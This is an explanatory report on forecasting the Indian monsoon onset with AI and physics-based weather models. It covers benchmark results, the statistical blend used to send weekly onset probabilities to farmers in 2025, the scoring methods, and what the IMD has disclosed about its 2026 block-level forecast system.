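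By these measures, some ensembles were still useful at about 20 days. Over the whole 30 days, the IFS and NeuralGCM both had positive Brier skill scores, and the IFS scored higher. But the IFS was worse than NeuralGCM, and even climatology, at giving higher probabilities to periods with onset than to periods without it.

Several of the models also gave raw probabilities that were too high when they forecast a strong chance of onset in a given period. With a raw forecast of 80 per cent, for example, the risk that the rains would not arrive in that period would be more than 20 per cent. The 2025 programme therefore calibrated the probabilities before sending them to farmers.

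Climatology is also fairly easy to beat, because the average date stays the same however the season develops. A farmer who sees no rain by late June knows that the onset is still to come. Aitken and colleagues built a reference forecast that accounts for this, and it outperformed NeuralGCM's raw probabilities. So a model can be more accurate than climatology and still give farmers little information beyond what they could have worked out from the weather so far.

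### How reliable are these results?

The monsoon arrives once a year, so six seasons in ten cells give only 60 onsets. Rainfall also tends to rise and fall together across the core monsoon zone, so one unusual year can affect many of the cells. Masiwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for a definitive ranking.

Some of the test years also overlap with AIFS's training data, which runs to 2022, so only 2023 and 2024 were fully outside it. NeuralGCM's training data stopped at 2018, before all six test years. Any advantage AIFS got from the overlap may be small, because it was trained to predict short-term changes in the weather rather than onset dates, but the test cannot rule it out.

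To get more independent cases, Masiwal and colleagues ran the openly available AI models on 1965 to 1978, before the models' training data begin. India is unusually well suited to this test because its rain gauge records go back to 1901. But satellites supplied much less information from 1965 to 1978, so the hindcasts started from a less accurate picture of the atmosphere.

With these years included, the models did better relative to climatology, and most were at least as good as it at 16–30 days. But much of this relative improvement came from an increase of about a day in climatology's mean error, possibly because onset dates varied more before 1979. GraphCast had a larger error and more false alarms than climatology in every set of years. Apart from FuXi-S2S, which had only three new years of hindcasts, the general findings changed little between periods. The two-week result is therefore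 fairly reliable, though the differences between individual models remain uncertain.

### Why the Chicago team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM

The team did not simply take the two models with the best scores. It ruled out the other AI models one by one:

- **FuXi-S2S:** the team could not run it quickly from real-time data, and its developers had not released the code.
- **GraphCast:** it had too little skill at a lead time of several weeks.
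- **FuXi:** in some years and places, it never predicted an onset at all.
- **GenCast:** it scored well, but it needed about 100 times as much computing time as the other AI models, so the team could not test it on enough years.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts*, a conference summary by Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), describes the AI models' performance as comparable to that of the IFS. The AI models' main advantage was that the team could run decades of hindcasts with exactly the version it would use in the season, which it needed to learn how far to trust each model. The IFS hindcasts in the benchmark covered only 2004 to 2023.

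The team also avoided sending forecasts to areas where long dry spells had often followed the onset or where onset dates varied widely within a cell. Farmers there arguably need a forecast most, but a single forecast for a large cell would have been more likely to mislead them.

### The stalled monsoon of 2025

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached Kerala early and a dry spell lasted from 28 May to 17 June. Neither model's training data included that season.

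Masiwal and colleagues published maps of the forecasts that AIFS and NeuralGCM made from the conditions of 20 May, four days before the Kerala onset. Both models predicted heavy rain in the south in late May, followed by almost three weeks of dry weather over much of central India. They also predicted that the Somali jet, the low-level wind that carries moisture from the coast of East Africa towards India, would strengthen, weaken and then recover in mid-June. Climatology would have shown the rain moving steadily north from early June. Either model would have given a useful warning to a farmer near Nagpur who was using the date of the Kerala onset to estimate when the rains would arrive.

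The dry spell began eight days after the forecasts started and ended 28 days after. Getting its timing roughly right that far ahead is impressive, but the maps show forecasts from only one date. The scores for the core monsoon zone cover all the forecasts made twice a week from 2 May until the rains arrived:

| | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–15 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
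| False alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| **16–30 days ahead** | | | |
| Mean error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, both models were much better than climatology on error, misses and false alarms. Further ahead, AIFS was worse than climatology on all three, while NeuralGCM had a smaller error and fewer misses but slightly more false alarms. NeuralGCM's probabilities were also more skilful at short range, with a Brier skill score of 18 per cent for the first 15 days and 4.7 per cent for the whole 30.

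Graham and Hoyer (2025) give Google's more enthusiastic account in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, writing that NeuralGCM, blended with other models and historical data, accurately predicted the onset "up to a month in advance". The scores of the two models on their own do not support so broad a claim. The article's map shows a forecast made 15 days ahead, within the range where both models did well.

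The published maps start from ERA5 data, which become available only after several days, so nobody could have made those exact forecasts on 20 May. Masiwal and colleagues repeated the forecasts with the data available at the time and found broadly the same pattern, with some differences in the scores.

### Can the models recognise a false onset?

The benchmark's 2 June rule leaves out many of the early wet spells that most endanger seedlings. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the same seven models on false onsets. To predict a false onset, a model has to predict both the wet spell and the long dry spell after it.

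The researchers first adjusted the definitions of wet and dry to suit each model. If a model generally predicts too little rain, its forecast of a real wet spell may fall below a threshold based on gauges. They therefore matched thresholds by how often rainfall exceeded them. For example, if one wet spell in ten brings more than 60 mm at the gauges and one in ten brings more than 45 mm in the model, 45 mm in the model counts as 60 mm at the gauges. They left out each test year when setting its thresholds, so that data from that year could not inflate the model's score. The reference forecast was the historical chance of a false onset, based on 124 years of gauge records.

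In the core monsoon zone, both the AI and the physics-based models had some skill. The ensembles improved on the historical odds at all lead times up to 30 days. Yes-or-no forecasts were good up to ten days ahead and weaker from 11 to 30 days, with large differences between regions. As with ordinary onsets, the higher forecast probabilities were overestimates.

Gupta and colleagues also looked at well-documented false onsets from the past. The successful forecasts reproduced how the winds briefly resemble the monsoon and then collapse. This suggests that the models capture the large-scale cause of the dry spell rather than getting a few showers right by luck. The work is so far a conference summary with no figures for forecast skill, so it does not show whether a warning would be accurate enough for a farmer to delay sowing.

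### Three to four weeks ahead in late 2026

Since 2025, forecasters have made some progress at the lead times where the benchmark found little skill. The best evidence comes from the AI Weather Quest, an international competition that ECMWF began in August 2025. Teams submit live global forecasts every week for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each place, they give the probability that rainfall, temperature or air pressure will be in each of five ranges, from unusually low to unusually high. A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than climatology, and 1 means it is perfect.

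Scores for rain are still close to zero. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first season, September to November 2025, the physics-based models of all six participating weather centres did worse than climatology. The team's entry, MicroDuet, won that season with rainfall scores of only 0.06 to 0.07. Monsoon onset should be somewhat easier to predict than a given week's rain, but such low scores make a precise onset forecast four weeks ahead unlikely.

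MicroDuet uses machine learning to correct systematic errors in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. One part learns the typical errors for each place and time of year, and another blends the forecasts with recent weather and climatology. Guan and colleagues applied the method to ECMWF's raw forecasts for 2016 to 2024 and tripled the forecasts' skill for rainfall, which had been low. The method also doubled the average skill of an AI model.

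*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that MicroDuet significantly outperformed the IFS for every variable and at both lead times in the first six months. Few purely data-driven models can match this, and the best of them had a clear advantage only for rainfall. The few AI systems that significantly beat the leading physics-based models all used physics-based forecasts as an input.

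ECMWF has built a version of AIFS, called AIFS-SUBS, for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, which Schloer and colleagues described in July 2026. It moves forward 24 hours at a time, so it needs 42 steps to reach six weeks instead of 168, and errors have fewer chances to build up. Overall, it is about as accurate as the IFS and uses about 200 times less energy per run, although it works on a coarser grid. In the competition, a version of it predicted rainfall in the third week significantly better than the IFS did.

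The Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow-moving area of tropical cloud, affects India's monsoon. AIFS-SUBS predicted its cloud pattern up to 33 days ahead, compared with 25 for the IFS. The test covered only five years, and the two models were much closer when it included winds as well as cloud. AIFS-SUBS still lacks an ocean and a land surface, and Schloer and colleagues expect that adding them would help most over land and in the tropics.

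Their tests also showed why an AI model built for shorter forecasts struggles at this range. AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble for such forecasts, still uses six-hour steps and developed strong biases when they ran it beyond about two weeks. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns of physically impossible features after ten days, especially under high ground. India's 2025 programme used a different version of AIFS, but that version also used six-hour steps, and the Chicago team ran it for up to 35 days.

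The models in the benchmark are already dated. A new version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as the IMD's launch. It adds ocean waves, more information about the land surface and more levels in the upper atmosphere, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. New hindcasts over India would be needed to show whether it forecasts onset better or worse than version 1.0.

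The competition's main scores cover the whole globe, so it cannot yet settle that question either. ECMWF is adding regional scores and forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation for the competition's second year. So far, the largest gains at three to four weeks have come from correcting and combining the models' forecasts. The Chicago team also used this approach to turn AIFS and NeuralGCM output into a forecast for farmers.

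## How are rainfall forecasts turned into weekly onset probabilities?

AIFS and NeuralGCM forecast rainfall amounts, but a farmer choosing a sowing date needs to know how likely the monsoon is to begin next week or the week after. In the agriculture ministry's 2025 programme, a statistical model converted the rainfall forecasts into weekly onset probabilities. It started from the record of past onset dates in each area, updated the odds for every week that passed without an onset, and then adjusted them using the two models' forecasts. Aitken and colleagues, who designed the statistical model, have published its formulas, code and scores. The IMD has only outlined its own 2026 system, so the 2025 model is the best available guide to how such a forecast can work.

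### What counts as the onset

The 2025 system used a modified version of a definition that the climate scientists Vincent Moron and Andrew Robertson published in 2014. Local onset is the first day that meets four conditions:

- At least 1 mm of rain falls, and the day begins a five-day wet spell.
- The five days together bring at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell at that place.
- No ten-day period in the following 30 days brings less than 5 mm in total.
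- The IMD has already declared the onset over Kerala.

Suppose a typical wet spell in one place brings 40 mm. Rain that starts on 8 June and totals 55 mm meets the first two conditions. If only 3 mm then falls between 18 and 27 June, the early rain was a false onset. If the next big wet spell starts on 30 June and no such dry spell follows it in July, the local onset was 30 June.

The Kerala condition came partly from focus groups, in which farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, even when no long dry spell followed. Aitken and colleagues reasoned that forecasts of such early onsets would be unlikely to change anyone's plans.

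The third condition rules out false onsets, but it also makes the onset very hard to forecast. To confirm an onset 15 days ahead, a model has to predict rain for the next 45 days, because a dry spell in the 30 days after the onset could disqualify the date. An onset 30 days ahead requires a 60-day forecast. No current AI model has useful skill for rain at that range.

Even local observers cannot confirm an onset until a month after it happens. A farmer who has just had five wet days knows that the first two conditions are met but can only guess about the third.

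The Chicago team therefore used the AI models mainly to look for wet spells, and relied largely on the historical record to judge whether a wet spell at that time of year was likely to last.

### Past onset dates as a probability curve

The IMD's rain-gauge records cover 124 years. Applying the onset definition to each year gives a list of past onset dates for each forecast box, which spans two degrees of latitude and two of longitude.

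The simplest way to turn the list into probabilities is to count. If the onset came between 10 and 16 June in 31 of the 124 years, that week gets 25 per cent. Counting works badly at the edges of the season, where one week in July might have three onsets and the next none, purely by chance. Aitken and colleagues therefore smoothed the dates with a method called kernel density estimation:

f(x) = (1/n) × [N(x − d₁) + N(x − d₂) + … + N(x − dₙ)]

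Here d₁ to dₙ are the onset dates in n past years, and N is a bell curve centred on zero. The formula centres a bell curve on each past date and averages the curves. The height of the averaged curve, f(x), shows how likely onset is around date x, and the area under it over seven days is the probability that onset falls in that week.

The width of the bell curves, σ, determines how far each year's influence spreads. With a σ of four days, for example, a year with an onset on 15 June would count about 60 per cent as much towards 11 or 19 June as towards 15 June, and about 14 per cent as much towards 7 or 23 June. The resulting curve reproduces chance variations in the record if σ is too small, and blurs real differences between weeks if it is too large. The team set σ separately for each box with the Sheather–Jones method, a standard procedure that estimates from the data which width will give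 the smallest error.

Aitken and colleagues call the result static climatology and use it as the first of their two baselines. It contains more information than the single average date that the AI model benchmark used to measure errors in days. It weights every past year equally, so the curve is the same even in a year when the Pacific Ocean is unusually warm.

### Updating the odds when the rains are late

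By late June, static climatology gives most of its probability to dates that have passed, even if the rains have not arrived. The evolving-expectations model corrects this. It removes the probability of every date that has gone by and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100 per cent:

chance of onset next week, given none so far = original chance for next week ÷ original chance of no onset by today

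Aitken and colleagues give the example of a box centred at 18°N and 80°E, mostly in Telangana. The chance of onset in the week after 26 June is 9 per cent under static climatology, but 42 per cent under the evolving-expectations model if the rains have not begun by 26 June. These figures imply that about 21 per cent of the original onset probability fell after that date (0.09 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.21).

The same calculation can be done by counting years. The onset had not come by 26 June in about 26 of 124 years, and in about 11 of those 26 it came in the following week. For a farmer still waiting on 26 June, only the 26 late years are relevant, so the chance of onset in the next week is about 11 in 26.

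Early in the season the two models hardly differ, because almost all of the probability still lies ahead. The gap grows as the onset becomes later. Comparing a new model only with static climatology therefore makes it look most valuable in late seasons, when much of the apparent gain is simple arithmetic. Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should go out to farmers only if it beats their second baseline, the evolving-expectations model.

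That baseline represents an idealised farmer who knows the whole record of past onsets and updates it perfectly. Real farmers' expectations vary much more, as J-PAL found in Telangana, so a forecast that only matched the baseline could still help many of them. But some farmers know things about their local weather that the gauges don't record, and Aitken and colleagues accept that no forecaster could include every farmer's private knowledge.

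### Adding the rain forecasts

The blended model combines the evolving-expectations model with AIFS and NeuralGCM. For each box and each forecast date, it gives probabilities for five outcomes, which are an onset in the first, second, third or fourth week, or later. It uses the following inputs for each of the four weeks:

| Input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chance of onset that week from the evolving-expectations model | Shows how plausible an onset is at this point in the season |
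| Wettest five days starting that week in AIFS, minus the local onset threshold | Looks for a wet spell |
| The same from NeuralGCM, using the average of 30 runs | Looks for a wet spell |
| Driest ten days starting that week in AIFS | Looks for a dry spell |
| The same from NeuralGCM | Looks for a dry spell |
| The first three inputs multiplied together, in pairs and all at once (four inputs) | Lets the weight of one depend on the others |

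The team converted the chance of onset to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), the scale used in the rest of the calculation. A chance of 50 per cent becomes 0, 42 per cent becomes −0.3 and 9 per cent becomes −2.3. The team limited the chances to between 0.01 and 99 per cent because 0 and 100 per cent would become infinite.

The table describes nine inputs a week, or 36 in all. A multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes that fall into several categories, turns them into probabilities. For each week k from one to four, it calculates:

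log(Pₖ ÷ P_later) = constant + sum of (coefficient × input) over all 36 inputs

Pₖ is the probability of an onset in week k, and P_later is the probability of an onset after the fourth week. Suppose the right-hand side implies that an onset in the first, second, third and fourth weeks is respectively 1, 5, 2 and 1 times as likely as a later one. These ratios, plus 1 for a later onset, add up to 10. Dividing each by 10 gives probabilities of 10, 50, 20 and 10 per cent for the four weeks, and 10 per cent for a later onset.

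All 36 inputs affect every week's probability. For instance, if AIFS forecasts a strong wet spell in the first week, the regression can raise the probability of onset in that week and lower it for the third, since the onset can happen only once.

The team estimated the coefficients from hindcasts for 2000 to 2024, started twice a week from May until the onset in each of 32 boxes. For each of four weeks, the model has 36 coefficients and a constant, making 148 numbers to estimate. The 32 boxes and 25 years provide about 800 onsets, and onset often comes to neighbouring boxes at the same time, so there are fewer independent observations than hindcasts.

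#### How the model discounts a false onset

The definition of onset excludes early wet spells that failed, so they are not in the list of past onset dates. The evolving-expectations model therefore gives a low chance of onset to weeks in which early rain often fails, even if those weeks tend to be wet. Because of that low chance, the regression gives a lower probability of onset when rain is forecast for those weeks.

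In a simplified version with two outcomes, onset or no onset, suppose a forecast of heavy rain multiplies the odds of onset by four. In a week with a historical chance of 42 per cent, the odds rise from 0.72 to 2.9, which is a chance of 74 per cent. In a week with a historical chance of 2 per cent, the same forecast raises the chance only to about 8 per cent. The multiplied inputs add some flexibility by allowing heavy rain to have a weaker effect in early June, say, than in late June.

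They also prevent double counting. The AI models and the historical record often point to the same week, partly because the models were trained on data from the same climate that the gauges recorded. If the regression added both in full, its probabilities would be too high. A negative coefficient on the product of the two reduces their combined effect.

The driest ten-day total is a weaker signal. The regression uses it as a sign of a long dry spell within the forecast period, but most of the 30 days after a possible onset in the fourth week fall beyond that period. The team did not multiply this input by the chance of onset, because the dry spell and the onset it would disqualify usually fall in different weeks.

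#### Changing weights and fixed errors

The regression has separate coefficients for each week, so it can give AIFS a large weight for rain in the next few days and little weight four weeks ahead. An ordinary average of several models uses the same weights at every lead time.

The constants also correct steady errors in the rain forecasts. If a model's five-day totals in the second week are always 10 mm too low, fitting the regression to past onsets lowers the forecast total needed to indicate onset. This correction is the same everywhere for a given lead time, so it would not fix a model that is too dry in Rajasthan and too wet in Odisha.

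Aitken and colleagues give two reasons for forecasting by week rather than by day. The first is that the number of coefficients in the method grows with the square of the number of periods, so daily probabilities for 28 days would need more than 7,000, far too many to estimate from 800 onsets. The second is that onset dates vary within a box, so a single day would often be wrong for part of it.

Averaging NeuralGCM's 30 runs also discards information. If 15 runs show 80 mm and 15 show nothing, the regression receives 40 mm, the same as if all 30 had shown 40 mm. The regression can reflect how reliable such averages have been in the past, but not whether the runs agree on a particular day.

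### Scoring the probabilities

Aitken and colleagues used three measures to score large numbers of forecasts, because a single forecast of 50 per cent is neither right nor wrong.

The Brier score, which the benchmark also used, here adds up the squared errors for all five outcomes. Take the forecast of 10, 50, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, and suppose the onset comes in the second week:

(0.1)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.2)² + (0.1)² + (0.1)² = 0.32

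An even forecast of 20 per cent for each outcome would do worse, with a score of 0.80.

The Brier score ignores the order of the weeks. If the onset comes in the fourth week, the forecast above scores 1.12, and if it comes after the fourth week, it also scores 1.12, although the forecast was further out in the second case. The ranked probability score deals with this by comparing running totals. By the end of each period, the example forecast gives a total chance of 10, 60, 80, 90 and 100 per cent. The outcome is 0 in the first week and 1 from the second week on:

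(0.1)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.22

The even forecast scores 0.60. The example forecast would score 1.02 if the onset came in the fourth week and 1.82 if it came later, so the larger miss now gets a worse score.

The third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), tests how well a model ranks weeks by their chance of onset. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forecast for a week in which the onset came gave a higher chance of onset than a randomly chosen forecast for a week in which it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not measure calibration, so a model whose probabilities are all too high can still have a good AUC.

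To compare models, the team converted the first two into skill scores, which measure the percentage improvement over static climatology. The evolving-expectations model scores above zero, so a positive skill score alone does not justify sending a forecast.

### How much the blend improved the forecast

The blended model beat both baselines on all three measures in every test period. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the lead time and the baseline:

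| Period | Lead time | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | One week | Static climatology | Brier score about 25% better |
| 2000–2024 | One week | Evolving expectations | Brier score about 15% better |
| 2000–2024 | All, up to four weeks | Static climatology | Brier score 5–10% better, ranked probability score 20–25% better, AUC 3–5 points higher |
| 1965–1978 | Up to three weeks | Evolving expectations | Smaller than in 2000–2024 |
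| 2025 | All, up to four weeks | Static climatology | Brier and ranked probability scores about 20% better, AUC 20 points higher |

In 2000–2024, the blend's improvement over both baselines shrank steadily with lead time but was still positive in the fourth week. In 1965–1978, the blend had no clear advantage over the evolving-expectations model beyond three weeks. A fourth-week forecast therefore depends mostly on the historical record, and the AI models contribute a little at most.

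Aitken and colleagues give the one-week improvement over static climatology as 25 per cent in their results and 30 per cent in their discussion. The lower figure fits their other numbers better. They report that the evolving-expectations model is about 10 per cent better than static climatology in the first week, and a further 15 per cent improvement on that model brings the total to about 24 per cent. So well over a third of the gain comes from taking into account that the rains have not started yet, which does not require AI.

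They note that a one-week skill score of this size is similar to those of leading American and European forecasts of rain four to five days ahead. The comparison is loose because predicting the monsoon's onset over a 200-km box is different from predicting daily rain in Europe or the United States.

#### The AI models on their own

NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident, so the team corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve relating past forecast probabilities to how often the onset followed. Calibration helped, but NeuralGCM still did not beat the evolving-expectations model beyond one or two weeks. At one week, the blended model's skill score was about 7 percentage points higher than calibrated NeuralGCM's.

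This result is stricter than the benchmark's finding that the AI models beat climatology for about two weeks. Sending NeuralGCM's output straight to farmers could have left some of them worse informed about the third and fourth weeks than before.

#### Compared with an ordinary average

Forecasters commonly combine models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. For example, every forecast might be 50 per cent evolving expectations, 30 per cent NeuralGCM and 20 per cent AIFS. Aitken and colleagues compared their blended model with the average whose weights gave the highest skill in the ranked probability score over 2000–2024. No forecaster could have known those weights in advance, yet the blended model still did better on all three measures.

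In 1965–1978, the blend did better than a simple average on two of the three measures. The average did slightly better on the third, the ranked probability score, which the team had used to choose the blend's weights. The blend is therefore probably better than a simple average, but its advantage is less certain outside the years used to design it.

AIFS may gain most from the regression because it makes a single forecast, which either shows an onset in a given week or does not. In an average, a forecast wet spell that falls 2 mm short of the threshold counts the same as no rain. The regression uses the amount of rain, so that wet spell still raises the chance of onset.

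#### The 2025 season

The blended model's lead over static climatology was unusually large in 2025, mainly because climatology did very badly when the monsoon stalled that year. The model was about as accurate as in a typical year.

The 2025 season still provides the cleanest test because the team uploaded its forecasts to a public archive as it produced them, before anyone knew when the rains would come. But the scores cover at most 21 of the 32 boxes, in a single season. The monsoon had already passed four boxes when the messages began. In seven of the remaining 28, local onset had occurred before any forecast went out, so Aitken and colleagues excluded the forecasts for those boxes.

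The seven boxes still received forecasts because the team, after discussions with the programme's partners, kept sending them to each box until the IMD had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of it. In five more boxes, forecasts went out to farmers one to three days after local onset, as the programme defined it.

### Could the scores be too high?

To test the model on 2000–2024, the team left out one year at a time, estimated the coefficients from the other years and forecast the missing year. For 1965–1978 and 2025, it used coefficients estimated from all of 2000–2024. The model was therefore never tested on a year used to estimate its coefficients, but Aitken and colleagues list three other ways in which the scores could overstate its skill.

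First, as in the benchmark, the AI models' training data overlap with the test years. If the models' rain forecasts are unusually good for those years, the regression will give them too much weight in future. The team thinks the effect is small, partly because the models showed no sign of doing significantly better in their training years in the benchmark.

The second problem, sometimes called the winner's curse, is that the team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM partly because they had scored well, and some of that success may have been luck. Most of the models in the benchmark had similar skill, which limits how much luck could have mattered.

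The third is the same problem at the next step, where the team also tried several forms of the regression and kept the best. Aitken and colleagues expect little bias from this because they compared only a limited number of candidates.

The three test periods are exposed to these problems to different degrees:

| | 2000–2024 | 1965–1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models trained on these years? | Mostly | No | No |
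| Years used to choose the AI models? | In part | Yes | No |
| Years used to choose the form of the blend? | Yes | No | No |

Only 2025 avoids all three, and it is one unusual season. The smaller gains in 1965–1978 could mean that the 2000–2024 scores are somewhat too high, or they could reflect the poorer weather data from before the satellite era.

The definition of onset depends on when the IMD declares the monsoon over Kerala, which NeuralGCM does not forecast. When the team scored NeuralGCM on its own, it used the median date, 2 June, instead, which could have put the model at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the tests with a fixed date of 1 June for every year, and again with no Kerala condition. The main findings held, although a few of the closer comparisons changed.

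With fewer years of rain-gauge data, the evolving-expectations model became less accurate, but the blended model lost very little accuracy. Aitken and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts already contain some of the information that a longer record provides. If so, the method could work in regions with shorter records, such as East Africa.

### What the IMD has disclosed about its own system

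Officials have explained the method behind the IMD's 2026 system in only a few sentences. According to Outlook Business, the earth sciences minister, Jitendra Singh, said it "combines existing numerical weather prediction models with AI". In a report from the launch, Sharma also lists extended-range prediction systems and statistical techniques as components.

Most of the other details, including the IITM's blend of two models, come from exam-preparation sites. KPIAS Academy's *IMD launches block level monsoon forecast system* and SuperKalam (2026) agree about the blend, and the latter also mentions global weather models. All three summaries may derive from the same newspaper coverage, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

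| | Agriculture ministry's 2025 system | Stated about the IMD's 2026 system | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Five-day wet spell above a local threshold, no ten days under 5 mm in the next 30, after onset over Kerala | Five continuous days of rain, no prolonged dry spell in the next 30 days | Rain thresholds, length of a "prolonged" dry spell, whether the Kerala date matters |
| Weather models | AIFS and NeuralGCM | Two models blended; numerical prediction combined with AI | Which models |
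| Historical data | 124 years of rain-gauge records | About a century of weather data | Whether the odds change as weeks pass without an onset |
| Method of combining | Multinomial logistic regression | A blending framework from the IITM | The formula and weights |
| Accuracy | Three scores, two baselines | Error of about four days | Lead time, test years and baseline |

The onset rule is the closest match. Ravichandran's description, which Rediff reported, has the same five-day and 30-day periods as the Chicago team's definition. Under both definitions, confirming an onset 28 days ahead would require knowing the rainfall up to day 58, which no model can forecast usefully. The IMD must therefore have some substitute for the last few weeks, most likely the historical record.

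There is also circumstantial evidence that the IMD's blend is derived from the 2025 model. The agriculture ministry had planned to add the IITM's physics-based models to the earlier framework, and Aitken and colleagues note that their regression could include such models. They also thank Ravichandran and Mohapatra, the IMD's director general, for discussions about the work. None of this shows that the IITM used the same regression, since it could have developed a different method for the same purpose. A blend of one AI model and one physics-based model would also fit Singh's description at least as well as a blend of AIFS and NeuralGCM.

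If the IMD doesn't update its odds when the rains are late, its forecasts will be weakest in delayed seasons, when farmers most need them. A developing El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, may also make block forecasts harder in 2026, according to SuperKalam's digest of the explainer. The historical component of the 2025 model takes no account of El Niño. If the IMD treats past years the same way in 2026, the rain forecasts would have to make up for that omission.

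Singh's figure of a four-day error is hard to interpret. Weekly probabilities don't give a single date from which to measure an error, so the IMD must have chosen one, perhaps the most likely date or the middle of the most likely week. How far ahead the forecast was made matters even more. In the core monsoon zone in 2025, AIFS and NeuralGCM had mean errors of about two and a half days for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and five to seven days for longer-range forecasts. By that standard, a four-day error would be poor for a forecast made one week ahead but good for one made four weeks ahead.

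Aitken and colleagues planned to archive the blended model's forecasts publicly again in 2026. If the IMD publicly archived its weekly probabilities too, researchers could score both systems on the same onsets, although they would first have to average the IMD's blocks over the blended model's much larger boxes.

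## How accurate can a forecast for a single block be?

An average Indian block covers about 456 square kilometres, or roughly 21 km by 21 km. In the agriculture ministry's 2025 system, roughly 100 blocks in central India shared one forecast. The IMD's 2026 system gives each block its own probabilities. Whether the separate forecasts are more accurate depends on where the extra detail comes from, which the IMD has not published.

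The 2025 system used two weather models, AIFS and NeuralGCM. In central India, an AIFS grid box is about one and a half times the size of an average block, while a NeuralGCM grid box could hold nearly 200 blocks. But a fine grid does not guarantee accurate detail. Two weeks ahead, neither model can reliably predict which of two neighbouring blocks a storm will hit.

### From a box to a block

The simplest method is to copy the box's probabilities to every block in it. If the box has a 50 per cent chance of onset in the second week, each block is also given 50 per cent. This makes the map look more detailed but adds no information.

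Interpolation blends the values of neighbouring boxes according to distance. A block midway between the centres of two boxes, one with a 30 per cent chance and the other with 50 per cent, gets 40 per cent. This removes sudden jumps at box edges and may improve accuracy slightly where the monsoon advances steadily. It cannot pick out a dry valley behind a range of hills, because the valley does not show up in either box's value.

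Local rainfall history adds information. If gauges show that onset in one block usually comes five days later than in the box as a whole, forecasters can shift the box's probabilities five days later. Suppose the box has chances of 10, 50, 20 and 10 per cent for the next four weeks, and 10 per cent for later. If each week's probability is spread evenly over its seven days, the block's chances become about 3, 21, 41 and 17 per cent, with 17 per cent for later. The most likely week changes from the second to the third. But the correction is the same every year, so it doesn't help when the first rains happen to miss a block that usually gets them early.

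Downscaling estimates local detail from the large-scale weather in each forecast. Forecasters can run a finer physics-based model over a small area, or train a statistical or AI model on past examples of large-scale weather and the resulting local rain. A trained model might learn that strong westerly winds bring rain to one side of a ridge and leave the other side dry. The local detail then changes with the forecast winds, but any error in those winds affects it too, so downscaling is most useful in the first week or so. Rediff reports that the IMD's separate rainfall pilot in Uttar Pradesh uses AI downscaling. The pilot's forecasts stop at ten days.

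The best clue to the IMD's method for blocks is SuperKalam's summary, which links the finer scale to AI-based analysis and nearly a century of weather data. That suggests a historical correction, perhaps combined with another method. Researchers could learn more from the forecasts themselves. Identical probabilities across a large group of blocks would suggest that the IMD copied one forecast to all of them, and a smooth gradient would suggest interpolation. If the forecast onset in some blocks were always a few days later than in neighbouring blocks, the IMD would probably be using local history. If it were downscaling, the differences between blocks would change from week to week.

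### Rainfall records for individual blocks

Few blocks have a long rainfall record of their own. The IMD's long daily record uses only about one station for every five blocks. The record is on a one-degree grid, and in central India each grid box covers about 25 blocks of average size.

The IMD also produces a quarter-degree version, with boxes closer to the size of a block. Masiwal and colleagues chose the coarser grid for their benchmark because the set of stations behind the finer one has changed over time. They cite research that traced false trends in extreme rainfall, and a sudden increase around the mid-1970s, to such changes. A block's onset history taken from the finer grid could contain similar errors. If the block has no gauge, its history is also an estimate from stations elsewhere.

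The rain gauge network grew from about 2,000 gauges in 1992, when the IMD began monitoring rainfall by district, to more than 6,700 by July 2025, according to the India Meteorological Department's *Launch of Block-Wise Rainfall Monitoring Scheme (BRMS)* (2025). The new scheme extends the monitoring to blocks. The network planned for 2026 has about 10,300 gauges, which is 1.4 per block, or one for every 320 square kilometres.

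If the gauges were placed at random, that average would leave nearly a quarter of blocks without one. The IMD can spread them more evenly, but the gauges also have to work. SANDRP (2026), a network that monitors dams and rivers in South Asia, cites reports that more than half of Karnataka's 6,605 gauges were out of order. It also found that the IMD publishes no rainfall figures for at least 11 districts in Arunachal Pradesh, in the northeast. The block forecast covers neither state, but the same problems could arise elsewhere. By SANDRP's count, the IMD itself measures rain or snow at only about 2,400 sites, so it depends on other agencies for much of its data.

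A new gauge provides data for checking forecasts immediately, but building a history of onset dates takes years. If a block has only one gauge, a week-long fault in June could leave that year's onset date unknown, because the definition of onset requires daily rainfall totals for the wet spell and the 30 days after it.

### Differences between neighbouring blocks

The rains begin on different days in different parts of a box. Masiwal and colleagues found that, in the core monsoon zone, onset dates varied most within the northwestern boxes. The IMD's forecast covers most of Rajasthan and Gujarat, in India's northwest. A single forecast for a large box is least suitable where onset dates vary so much. Block forecasts could therefore help most there, but they are also harder to get right.

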